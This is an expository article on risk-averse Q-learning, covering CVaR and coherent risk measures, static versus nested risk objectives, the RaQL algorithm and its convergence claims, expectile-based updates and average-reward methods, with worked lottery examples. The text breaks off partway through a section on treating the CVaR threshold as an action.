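# Risk-averse Q-learning: coherent risk measures, augmented states and convergence guarantees

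## Q-learning, return distributions and coherent risk measures

Risk-averse Q-learning is a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that learn by trial and error to limit bad outcomes as well as earn a good average payoff. Ordinary Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, looks for the way of acting with the highest expected payoff. Risk-averse versions replace the expectation with a risk measure, which maps a whole distribution of payoffs to one number and gives the poor payoffs extra weight. Most of this literature uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst α share of outcomes, for a user-chosen α between 0 and 1.

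Demand for risk-averse methods comes from problems in which one bad run can do more harm than many good runs can make up for. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving, HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants among the applications. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, place such methods between the older traditions of risk-neutral control, which judges a system by its average outcome, and worst-case control, which judges it by the most harmful outcome that bounded disturbances can produce. CVaR covers the whole range between them, equalling the expectation at α = 1 and approaching the worst possible payoff as α falls towards 0.

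### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a,s′) for that move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action fix the distribution of the next state, whatever happened earlier. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one trajectory,

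Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because the transitions are random, Z is a random variable, and two runs of the same policy will usually produce two different returns.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general policies can use the entire history of states and actions, while a Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Using the history or the time does not increase the best achievable expected return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves what he calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs": a single deterministic stationary policy does at least as well as every history-dependent policy from every starting state.

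The Q-function gives the value of individual actions. Q⋆(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

Q⋆(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q⋆(s′,b) ],

with the sum over next states s′. Anyone who has the table Q⋆ has an optimal policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest entry.

The right-hand side also defines the Bellman operator T, which maps any table Q to an updated table TQ. T is a contraction. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any entry. Then their maxima over actions differ by at most d in every state, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and discounting multiplies it by γ. So the updated tables differ by at most γd. Applying T repeatedly therefore makes every starting table converge to the same fixed point, Q⋆. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce any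 initial error to less than 1% of its original size.

### The Q-learning update and why it converges

Applying T requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the learner changes one entry of its table:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − β) Q(s,a) + β [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ].

The step size β lies between 0 and 1. (Many papers write α for it, but here α is the risk level.) The update leaves all other table entries unchanged. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that for bounded rewards the table converges to Q⋆ with probability 1 under two conditions on how the learner gathers and uses its experience.

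- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes over successive visits sum to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits to every state-action pair is a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, since the outcomes are random. The step sizes must also shrink, but not too fast. If they shrink as 1/n² on the nth visit, their sum is finite and the estimate can stall short of its target. If they do not shrink at all, each new sample keeps moving the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward that sample. A step size of 1/n avoids both problems. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) adds that the visit and step-size conditions overlap, because the step sizes for a pair can only have an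 infinite sum if the pair is visited infinitely often.

The theorem also needs the contraction, and the clearest account of its role is in the proof by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. Write Δ for the error Q − Q⋆. Subtracting Q⋆(s,a) from both sides of the update gives

Δ(s,a) ← (1 − β) Δ(s,a) + β F, where F = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q⋆(s,a).

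The sampled target r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) is an unbiased estimate of (TQ)(s,a), so the average of F over next states is (TQ)(s,a) − (TQ⋆)(s,a). By the contraction, that average is at most γ times the largest error in the table. Each update therefore pulls the error, on average, towards a value smaller than the current largest error, and adds noise of limited variance that the shrinking step sizes average away. Jaakkola and his co-authors show that any process of this form converges to zero with probability 1.

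Watkins and Dayan instead proved convergence by building an artificial decision process from the learner's logged experience. The current Q-table is exactly optimal for this process, and they showed that the process tends to the real one. Their theorem covers tables with one entry per state-action pair; Watkins had already found that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. The theorem also extends to undiscounted problems as long as every trajectory ends in an absorbing goal state.

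An unbiased target is harder to obtain in risk-averse learning. An expectation is linear in the next-state probabilities, so one sampled transition estimates it without bias. CVaR is not linear in those probabilities, and the CVaR of a single observed number is that number, so averaging single-sample estimates gives the mean instead of the CVaR.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile: the highest level z such that the return X falls below z with probability at most α. CVaR averages these quantiles over all levels from 0 up to α,

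CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to α.

Here both measures are functions of the reward distribution, so higher values are better. Papers that use costs instead flip the signs and average the upper tail. Two lotteries show how the measures behave at α = 0.5.

| Lottery | Payoffs and probabilities | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 (0.2), 10 (0.5), 100 (0.3) | 25 | 10 | −14 |
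| B | 0 (0.5), 10 (0.5) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The worst half of lottery A contains the whole 0.2 of probability at −50 and another 0.3 from the payoff of 10. Its average is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The worst half of B is exactly its zero payoff, so its average is 0. A risk-neutral learner picks A, and a learner that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.5 picks B. B has the higher CVaR when α is below 7/9 (about 0.78), and A does when α is above it.

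For a return with a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is no higher than its VaR. This formula fails when single payoffs have positive probability, as they do in every finite example. In lottery A, the event "10 or less" has probability 0.7, and the average payoff within it is about −7.1. This is well above the CVaR of −14 because the correct calculation uses only part of the probability at 10. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), warned that careless definitions can make the measure incoherent when the distribution has jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, gave a version that stays coherent for discrete distributions.

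VaR is also ambiguous for distributions with jumps. Lottery B pays 0 with probability exactly 0.5, so any number from 0 to 10 splits its distribution in half. The definition above gives 10, while other authors use 0. CVaR is the same under both conventions because they differ only at isolated levels, which do not affect the integral.

### Coherence, and where VaR fails it

The word "coherent" comes from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have. For a measure ρ applied to rewards X and Y, these are as follows.

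- Monotonicity: if X never pays more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: a sure extra payment c raises the score by c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: scaling all payoffs by λ ≥ 0 scales the score, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The last property expresses mathematically the idea that diversification should not add risk. *Stochastic approximation for risk-aware Markov decision processes* (Huang and Haskell, 2019) gives this interpretation for costs, where the inequality is reversed. Given positive homogeneity, the property as stated here is equivalent to concavity, and many papers state it that way.

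VaR satisfies every property except superadditivity. For example, consider two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pays 0, with α = 0.05. Each loan has a VaR of 0, since its 4% chance of loss is under the 5% limit. The probability of at least one loss across the pair is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is over the limit, so the VaR of the sum is −100. Splitting the money equally between the loans therefore gives a VaR of −50, which is worse than the VaR of 0 from putting everything into one. CVaR is superadditive here, since each loan has a CVaR of −80 and the pair has a CVaR of −103.2, which is better than the individual total of −160.

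The quantile also does not depend on how bad the tail is. If the −50 in lottery A becomes −5,000, its VaR at α = 0.5 is still 10, while its CVaR drops to −1,994. Whether this is a drawback of VaR depends on the use. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that mixing an arbitrarily small probability of an extreme loss into a distribution can change CVaR by an arbitrary amount, and that the same holds for a broad class of coherent measures. VaR barely changes as long as that probability is small relative to α. CVaR's sensitivity makes it hard to estimate from a limited number of trials, but a designer who fears rare disasters wants that sensitivity.

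### Two ways to compute CVaR

Nearly every algorithm for CVaR starts from one of two formulas. The primal form is

CVaR_α(X) = sup over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − X)₊] },

where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. The number η acts as a threshold. The formula credits the threshold itself and then subtracts the expected shortfall below it, magnified by 1/α. Raising η a little gains one unit per unit of threshold and loses P(X < η)/α, so the gain stops where P(X < η) reaches α. The best threshold is therefore the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, built their portfolio method on this fact, which delivers the VaR and the optimized CVaR from one calculation.

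For lottery A at α = 0.5, the expression in braces equals 0.6η − 20 when η lies between −50 and 10, and −0.4η − 10 when η lies between 10 and 100. It peaks at −14 when η = 10. For lottery B, the expression equals 0 for every η from 0 to 10, the same interval over which the definitions of VaR differ.

The dual form leaves the payoffs alone and changes the probabilities:

CVaR_α(X) = the lowest E_q[X] over distributions q with q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every outcome x.

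Here p is the true distribution, and no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as it is under p. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe this factor as a perturbation budget, which is smallest at α = 1 and grows as α falls. At α = 0.5, the caps for lottery A are 0.4 on −50, 1 on 10 and 0.6 on 100. The expected value is lowest with probability 0.4 on −50 and the remaining 0.6 on 10, which gives 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14. For lottery B, the cap allows all the probability to move to the zero payoff.

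The two forms agree because they are dual linear programs. With a multiplier η on the constraint that the altered probabilities sum to one, the minimization for fixed η gives each outcome below η its maximum allowed weight and every other outcome zero. The minimum is η − (1/α) E[(η − X)₊], and maximizing it over η recovers the primal form.

The dual form is not specific to CVaR. Grand-Clément recounts that, on a finite set of outcomes, every coherent risk measure is the lowest expectation over some closed convex set of distributions, and only the set differs between measures. For the ordinary expectation, the set contains a single distribution. Superadditivity follows because the lowest expectation of X + Y is taken under one distribution, while the lowest expectations of X and Y can be taken under different ones, so the value of X + Y is at least the sum of the separate values.

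### Why the CVaR of the return does not split step by step

The Bellman equation relies on the tower property of expectations, which CVaR lacks. If s₁ is the state after the first step, then E[Z] = E[ E[Z | s₁] ], so one can compute the expected return from each next state and then average the results.

Playing lottery A in two stages shows this. A fair coin sends the learner to state U or state V. In U the payoff is −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In V it is 10 for certain. The overall payoffs and probabilities are those of lottery A. The expected payoffs in U and V are 40 and 10, and their average is 25, the correct mean. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is −20 in U and 10 in V. Averaging these gives −5, and taking the CVaR of the two values gives −20, but the correct answer is −14. The worst half of all trajectories contains 40% of those that pass through U and 60% of those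 that pass through V, so the correct answer cannot be calculated by taking the worst 50% in each state.

In control, the best policy may therefore depend on history. Suppose a learner first receives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal odds, lands in the same state either way, and then chooses lottery A or lottery B. The learner aims to maximize the CVaR of the total undiscounted reward at α = 0.5.

| Choice after a first reward of 0 | Choice after a first reward of 100 | CVaR of the total |
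|---|---|---|
| A | B | 25 |
| A | A | 15 |
| B | B | 5 |
| B | A | 5 |

The best policy chooses the riskier lottery after the bad start and the safer one after the good start. A stationary policy cannot do this because the state is the same in both cases, and randomizing between the lotteries does not improve its result beyond 15.

The primal form explains the pattern. The optimal threshold is η = 100, and the learner should minimize the expected shortfall of its total below 100. After a first reward of 0, the expected shortfall is 75 with lottery A and 95 with lottery B. After a first reward of 100, the total falls short only if the learner chooses A and it pays −50. The best choice therefore depends on the past only through the reward already collected.

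The example also shows time inconsistency. At the start, the optimal plan is to choose lottery A after a first reward of 0. But after receiving that reward, a learner that applies CVaR at α = 0.5 only to the remaining rewards prefers lottery B, whose CVaR is 0, to lottery A, whose CVaR is −14. Shapiro and Li stress that whether a policy is time consistent depends on the risk measure used to evaluate the later stages. For a given policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct later-stage measures under which the policy stays optimal. Because these measures depend on the policy, they are of little direct help to a learner that has not yet found it.

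### Static and nested risk

A risk measure ρ can be applied to a sequential problem in two ways. Static risk applies ρ once, to the return of the whole trajectory: ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). Nested risk applies ρ at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows: ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))). The two are equal when ρ is the expectation. Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the expectation and the worst case allow a static objective to be rewritten as a chain of such one-step measures, according to Shapiro and Li.

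The dual form shows how much static and nested CVaR can differ. Static CVaR applies the cap of 1/α to the whole trajectory, so extra weight on an early bad transition leaves less for later ones. Nested CVaR applies the cap separately at each step. In the two-stage version of lottery A, it doubles the probability of reaching U and then doubles the probability of −50 within U, so the bad payoff gets four times its true probability and the value is −20. Over ten steps at α = 0.5, static CVaR can multiply a trajectory's probability by at most 2, while nested CVaR can multiply it by up to 1,024. The nested value also depends on when the uncertainty resolves, and it is −14 when the same lottery is played in a single draw.

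In exchange, nested risk has a working Bellman equation. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, derive one for a broad class of risk measures and prove that Markov policies are optimal, and that stationary policies are optimal over an infinite horizon. Grand-Clément notes that monotonicity and translation invariance alone make the discounted Bellman operator a contraction. The original state space is sufficient, and Huang and Haskell run a form of Q-learning on it, with an extra inner loop to estimate the risk at each step.

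*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) observes that static risk is easier to interpret because it describes the return the user will see at the end of an episode. In the example with two lotteries, a learner that optimizes nested CVaR always picks B and ends with a static CVaR of 5, although 25 is achievable. To reach 25, a learner has to add information about the past to the state. In the primal form, this can be a running budget that tracks the reward collected so far against the threshold η. The budget is continuous even when the MDP is finite, and Hau and colleagues report that many authors have considered it inefficient for this reason. In the dual form, the added information can instead be a risk level, which changes from step to step and stays between 0 and 1. Other algorithms estimate the entire distribution of the return and compute the risk measure from it.

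## Applying the risk measure at every step

Nested risk needs no extra state variable, and over an infinite horizon it has an optimal stationary policy. The learner can therefore keep an ordinary table Q(s,a) and replace the expectation in the Bellman equation with a risk measure. *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (Ruszczyński, 2010) develops the theory for a known model. Learning the same table from experience is harder because a single sampled transition provides little information about the tail of the outcome distribution, and the algorithms below differ mainly in how they address this problem.

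### The case for nested risk

The main argument for nesting is time consistency. If two reward streams are identical up to some date, and the first always scores at least as well from then on, a time-consistent measure also ranks the first at least as high today. Static CVaR breaks this rule, as the switch from lottery A to lottery B in the earlier example showed. A learner with nested CVaR prefers B at both dates.

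Nesting is also the only way to get time consistency within a broad class of measures. Ruszczyński's representation theorem, as Huang and Haskell restate it, concerns measures that score the remaining rewards at every date. If such a measure is time consistent, has the usual coherence properties and gives a stream of zeros a score of zero, it must have the nested form r₀ + ρ₀(r₁ + ρ₁(r₂ + …)).

In this general form, each one-step measure may depend on the whole history. A Markov risk measure depends on the past only through the current state s, so the risk of moving on from s is the same however the learner reached it. Ruszczyński used Markov risk measures to derive dynamic programming equations and value iteration for finite-horizon and discounted problems. He also developed a policy iteration method for discounted problems and proved that it converges.

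Nested risk also protects against errors in the model. Bäuerle and Glauner connect it to distributionally robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the next-state distribution from a permitted set at every step. For CVaR, the dual form defines this set, which contains every distribution that makes no next state more than 1/α times as likely as the model predicts. The nested value is the lowest expected return that such an adversary can force, so it guarantees a minimum expected return even if the true transition probabilities are up to 1/α times the model's. A later section discusses whether nested risk is the right objective for a designer who trusts the model.

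### The risk-averse Bellman operator

For rewards, the operator is

(T_ρ Q)(s,a) = ρ_{s,a}( r(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ),

where ρ_{s,a} is the risk measure evaluated under the next-state probabilities P(·|s,a). As noted earlier, monotonicity and translation invariance alone make it a contraction. The proof is short.

Take two tables Q₁ and Q₂ that differ by at most d in any entry. In every next state s′,

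r(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q₁(s′,b) ≤ r(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q₂(s′,b) + γd.

The measure ρ_{s,a} is monotone, so applying it to both sides preserves the inequality. It is also translation invariant, so the constant γd passes through unchanged, which gives (T_ρ Q₁)(s,a) ≤ (T_ρ Q₂)(s,a) + γd. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the reverse bound, so the updated tables differ by at most γd. Repeated application of T_ρ therefore converges to a unique fixed point at the same geometric rate as in the risk-neutral case.

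The proof uses neither superadditivity nor positive homogeneity, so it also covers VaR and other measures that are not coherent. Positive homogeneity matters when deriving the recursion above from nested measures of the total discounted reward, the starting point of Delage's (2025) conference talk *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*. In these measures, the reward at time t carries the factor γᵗ, and positive homogeneity lets each stage pass one factor of γ outwards.

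### Why one sampled transition is not enough

The CVaR of a single sample is the sample itself, so a learner that applied CVaR to each observed target would converge to the risk-neutral Q-table for any value of α.

Larger samples reduce the bias without removing it. Suppose the value of the next state has the distribution of lottery A, which pays −50, 10 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is −14. With one draw, the estimate is the draw itself, which averages 25, the lottery's mean. With two draws, the estimate is the lower draw, which averages −3.5. With four draws, the estimate is the mean of the two lowest, which averages about −9.

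These errors are all optimistic because the sample version of the primal form chooses the best threshold for the draws at hand, which does at least as well on those draws as the true best threshold. A learner that always used two draws would still converge, but to the nested value of a different risk measure, the expected value of the lower of two draws. Algorithms that target CVaR itself need another way to remove the bias.

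### Risk-aware Q-learning

Huang and Haskell remove it by learning the threshold alongside the Q-table. Their algorithm, risk-aware Q-learning (RaQL), covers every risk measure that has a suitable saddle-point form. For rewards, this form is

ρ(X) = min over z, max over y of E[G(X, y, z)],

where G is concave in y, convex in z, and has bounded slopes. CVaR needs only y, with G(X,y) = y − (1/α)(y − X)₊, which is the primal form again. Another example is the mean minus a multiple (at most 1) of the expected shortfall below the mean. The variable z comes into play for measures that take the worst case over several mixtures of CVaRs, where it holds the mixture weights.

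In this form the expectation is outside G, so one sample gives an unbiased target if the threshold is correct. For lottery A at α = 0.5, the best threshold is 10. The payoffs 10 and 100 then both give a target of 10, while −50 gives 10 − 2 × 60 = −110. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−110) = −14, which is the correct value. Any other fixed threshold gives an average of −14 or less, so errors in the threshold make the learner too pessimistic.

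For CVaR with random rewards, an outer iteration of RaQL runs as follows.

1. The learner freezes the current Q-table and chooses an action, usually the best one in the table and sometimes a random one.
2. It observes a reward r and a next state s′, and computes x = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) from the frozen table.
3. It averages recent values of the threshold y for this state-action pair, and uses the average ȳ to form the target G(x,ȳ) = ȳ − (1/α)(ȳ − x)₊.
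4. It adjusts the threshold. If x is at least ȳ, y rises by the inner step size λ. If x is below ȳ, y falls by λ(1/α − 1).
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a total of L transitions, keeping the same action.
6. It moves the Q-values of the pairs it visited towards their latest targets, exactly as ordinary Q-learning would.

At α = 0.1, a sample below the threshold moves it nine times as far as a sample above it. The movements balance when one sample in ten falls below the threshold, which is how the VaR is defined. Averaging the recent thresholds steadies the estimate, particularly for risk measures whose G is flat or has kinks. The next outer iteration starts from the thresholds the previous one reached.

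Huang and Haskell state that, for any fixed L, the Q-table converges with probability 1 to the optimal nested Q-function if the step sizes meet the usual conditions and every state-action pair is visited infinitely often. Their proof separates the errors from the imperfect threshold and the imperfect Q-table, and bounds each by a multiple of the distance between the table and its limit.

The bound on the threshold error is doubtful when L is fixed, because it implies that the thresholds would be exact if the Q-table were. The inner step size depends only on the position within the inner loop and returns to its largest value at the start of every outer iteration, so random samples keep moving the threshold however accurate the table becomes. In lottery A, the average target falls by 0.4 for each unit that y is above 10 and by 0.6 for each unit that it is below, so some pessimistic bias should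 remain unless L grows or the inner steps also shrink from one outer iteration to the next.

### The stated convergence rate

The rate theorem uses outer step sizes of 1/nᵏ on the nth visit to a pair, with k between 1/2 and 1. To bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of outer iterations must be of order

[ V²M ln(VM^{3/2}/(δκε)) / (κ²ε²) ]^{1/k} + [ (1/κ) ln(V√M/ε) ]^{1/(1−k)},

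leaving out factors that depend on the exploration rate. Here M is the number of state-action pairs and V is the largest possible value, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The constant κ measures how much the error shrinks from one phase of learning to the next.

The first term comes from averaging out noise, and the second from working off the initial error. As k approaches 1, the steps shrink faster, which suppresses noise but makes the second term's exponent grow without bound. With k = 0.8, the first term grows roughly as ε^(−2.5), so halving the error takes nearly six times as many iterations. At k = 1, a separate bound applies, in which 1/ε is raised to a power proportional to 1/κ. Huang and Haskell point out that the dependence on ε matches an earlier bound for ordinary Q-learning. The bounds cover only outer iterations, each of which uses L transitions. A longer inner loop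 raises κ and so reduces the number of outer iterations.

The problem is κ, which is positive only if K_G K_S < 1 − γ. K_G is the Lipschitz constant of G, the most that G can change per unit change in its arguments. K_S bounds the distance between the best threshold for the current table and the best threshold for the optimal table, as a multiple of the difference in the expected value of G between the two thresholds. If the thresholds are a distance d > 0 apart, that difference is at most K_G d, so d ≤ K_S K_G d. K_G K_S is therefore at least 1 whenever the best threshold moves during learning, and the condition fails. The argument does not establish a rate for CVaR in any problem where the thresholds have to be learned, though the formula may well have the right form.

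The experiments were also less demanding than they first appear, because the problem was nearly risk-neutral and had a short horizon. Huang and Haskell tested RaQL on an inventory problem with 20 stock levels, 10 order sizes and random demand, averaging over 50 runs. Their CVaR setting corresponds to α = 0.9 in the convention used here, so the measure excludes only the best 10% of outcomes. The discount factor was 0.1, so rewards two steps ahead count for only 1% of their value. With L = 100, RaQL needed about as many outer iterations as ordinary Q-learning, but it took 31 seconds to bring the relative error down to 10%, compared with 0.4 seconds for ordinary Q-learning. With L = 1, it took 0.5 seconds.

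### Adapting the inner loop to a fixed budget

The theory gives no rule for dividing a limited number of transitions between the two loops. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026) study this problem in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* and identify one reason CVaR makes it worse. When a sample x falls below the threshold y, the target equals x/α − (1/α − 1)y, which is 5x − 4y at α = 0.2. A threshold too high by 1 therefore lowers the target by 4. This error passes into the Q-table, which then shifts the threshold that the inner loop estimates.

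They keep the objective and the form of the CVaR target, and change the training procedure in six ways:

- The inner step size for a pair depends on how often the current inner loop has visited that pair, instead of on the total number of inner steps.
- The inner step size also shrinks with the number of outer updates to the pair, at the same rate as the outer step size.
- During the first 5% of training, an extra correction pulls each threshold towards the sampled values.
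- For the first 60% of training, the learner picks the action with the fewest updates, and after that it picks the greedy action 90% of the time.
- The outer update averages several recent targets instead of using only the last, and the share it averages grows from 10% to 100%.
- Simple formulas set the outer exponent k, the scale of the inner steps and the loop length L. The length grows with the cube root of the budget per pair.

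The test problem is daily Bitcoin trading, using data from February 2018 to June 2026, with the first 70% for training. Market sentiment, its recent change and the latest return define 27 states, and the six actions are positions from fully short to fully long. Each of 20 random seeds was limited to 856,000 transitions. The table below gives the average gap between the learned values and their risk-averse Bellman update, computed from the training data. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more.

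| Change added | Mean gap, Q-values | Mean gap, state values |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings, L = 80) | 1.2202 | 1.1624 |
| Inner steps by visits to the pair | 3.5297 | 3.3499 |
| Inner steps shrink with outer updates | 0.6122 | 0.1211 |
| Early threshold correction | 0.6080 | 0.1207 |
| Broad coverage, then greedy actions | 0.2369 | 0.0950 |
| Averaging of targets | 0.2251 | 0.0601 |
| Automatic calibration | 0.1854 | 0.0535 |

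Used alone, the first change nearly triples the gap because it leaves larger steps late in training. Making the inner steps shrink across outer iterations then removes most of the error in the state values. This fits the objection to RaQL's convergence proof that the thresholds never settle if the steps keep restarting. The early correction adds little here, but with very small inner steps, every run diverged without it and succeeded with it.

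On the 918 test days, the adaptive learner earned 23.6% after transaction costs, compared with 19.2% for the fixed settings and 35.4% for holding Bitcoin throughout. Its largest fall from a peak was 6.5%, compared with 17.8% for the fixed settings and 52.2% for Bitcoin. These figures are weak evidence about risk-averse planning, because the trader's position does not affect the next market state and the task therefore involves little planning. The learner's risk was also almost the same as that of a constant 20% holding. Its volatility was 9.57% a year, compared with 9.59%, and its average loss on the worst 40% of days was 0.41%, compared with 0.42%. It probably learned to take the smallest positions available and to choose between long and short. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one asset and that the adaptive procedure has no convergence guarantee.

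### Single-loop methods and expectiles

The learner needs no inner loop if the risk measure is elicitable, meaning that it minimizes an expected loss, as the mean minimizes expected squared error. Each sample then gives an unbiased gradient of that loss, so the learner can update its estimate after each transition.

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took a step in this direction before the literature used the term. Ordinary Q-learning changes a table entry in proportion to the temporal difference, the gap between the sampled target and the current estimate. They apply a transformation to this gap instead of to the return, and their algorithms converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, extended the approach to general utility functions, including ones that reproduce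 typical human attitudes to gains and losses. The update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + β u( r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ),

where u is increasing and u(0) = 0. The entry stops drifting when the average of u over next states is zero. The number m that satisfies E[u(X − m)] = 0 is known as the utility-based shortfall of X. With u(x) = x, it is the mean, and the update is ordinary Q-learning.

The simplest risk-averse choice gives bad surprises more weight than good ones. Let u(x) = τx for positive x and (1 − τ)x for negative x. The fixed point is then the τ-expectile, which minimizes

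E[ τ (X − q)₊² + (1 − τ)(q − X)₊² ].

For rewards, τ = 1/2 gives the mean, and smaller values are more cautious, approaching the worst case as τ approaches 0. Expectiles of rewards are coherent for τ up to 1/2. For costs, the scale is reversed and τ must be at least 1/2. At τ = 0.2, a shortfall below the expectile counts four times as much as an equal excess above it. Lottery A then has an expectile of about −3.1, while lottery B, which pays 0 or 10 with equal odds, has an expectile of 2. The learner picks B, as it would under CVaR at α = 0.5.

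Delage presents a convergence theorem for expectiles and credits it to Shen and colleagues (2014) and to work by Hau and colleagues. If the Q-values are stored in a table, τ is strictly between 0 and 1, and the step sizes meet the conditions for ordinary Q-learning, the update converges with probability 1 to the optimal nested Q-function for both finite and discounted infinite horizons. For a coherent nested objective, this theorem is the closest counterpart to Watkins and Dayan's, because each update needs only one transition and no second estimate.

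This approach limits the choice of risk measure. Delage cites a theorem by Bellini and Bignozzi that expectiles are the only risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable. CVaR therefore cannot be learned this way from a single number per state-action pair, which is why RaQL also stores a threshold. Expectiles also respond to gains outside the bad tail, which CVaR ignores. If the best payoff in lottery A rises from 100 to 1,000, its CVaR at α = 0.5 stays at −14, but its expectile at τ = 0.2 rises from −3.1 to about 90. A designer who cares only about the bad tail would find this unacceptable, but one who wants large gains to offset moderate losses might prefer it.

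### Long-run average reward

Discounting makes little sense for systems that run indefinitely and whose performance matters equally at all times, such as a warehouse or a reservoir. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, apply nested risk to such problems. They divide the nested value of the first n rewards by n and maximize the result as n grows. The earlier contraction proof fails here because, with γ = 1, it shows only that the distance between tables does not grow.

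Their replacement is a mixing condition. Roughly, the risk measures for all state-action pairs must give some common minimum weight to the same future outcomes. The spread between the largest and smallest entries in the difference between two tables then shrinks, but the tables can still differ by a constant. The algorithm fixes this constant by subtracting a reference value, such as the table's average entry, at every update.

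The sampling bias still needs a remedy, and Wang and Delage use multi-level Monte Carlo, which corrects it with samples of random size. For each pair, the algorithm draws a random integer N from 0 upwards, with probability p(1 − p)ᴺ, and then draws 2ᴺ⁺¹ next states. It estimates the risk from all of them, from each half separately and from the first draw alone. The final estimate is

first-draw estimate + (full-sample estimate − average of the two half-sample estimates) / (p(1 − p)ᴺ).

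Dividing by the probability of N makes every sample size contribute its full correction on average. For lottery A at α = 0.5, the first-draw estimate averages 25. Going from one draw to two lowers this average by 28.5, going from two to four lowers it by about 5.5, and the later corrections bring it to exactly −14.

Wang and Delage prove that Q-learning with this estimator converges with probability 1 to an optimal table, and that the greedy policy becomes optimal. The conditions exclude pure CVaR, which gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail and so may violate the mixing condition. A mixture of CVaR and the mean qualifies if the mean has any positive weight. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state-action pair. Their proof that the variance is finite requires p < 1/2, but the expected number of samples per update is then infinite. In their experiments, the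 method also worked for values of p somewhat above 1/2, where the expected number is finite but the theorem does not apply.

Wang and Delage also adapt the single-loop update to average reward, which removes the need for a simulator. On a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions, with an expectile as the risk measure, the adapted update converged faster and with less variance than the multi-level method for the same number of samples. They leave its convergence as an open problem because the nonlinear function u makes the usual stability analysis difficult.

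The risk measure changes the policy more in some applications than in others. Under an expectile with τ = 0.1 on rewards, the risk-neutral policy's risk-adjusted cost was 13% above the optimum in an inventory problem, but only about 2% above it in machine replacement and reservoir management.

### Choosing the threshold as an action

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) avoids both the inner loop and the restriction to expectiles by changing the objective. The method scores each step by a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of the next immediate reward, given the history so far, and then adds up the discounted expected values of these scores. Unlike RaQL, it does not apply the risk measure to the value of the next state.

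This makes the problem risk-neutral in disguise. The primal form makes CVaR a maximum over a threshold η, and the learner can choose η itself, as an additional part of its action, before it sees the reward. Let w be the weight on CVaR, η the threshold chosen at the previous step and η′ the one for the next step. The modified reward is

(1 − w) r − (w/α)(η − r)₊ + γwη′.

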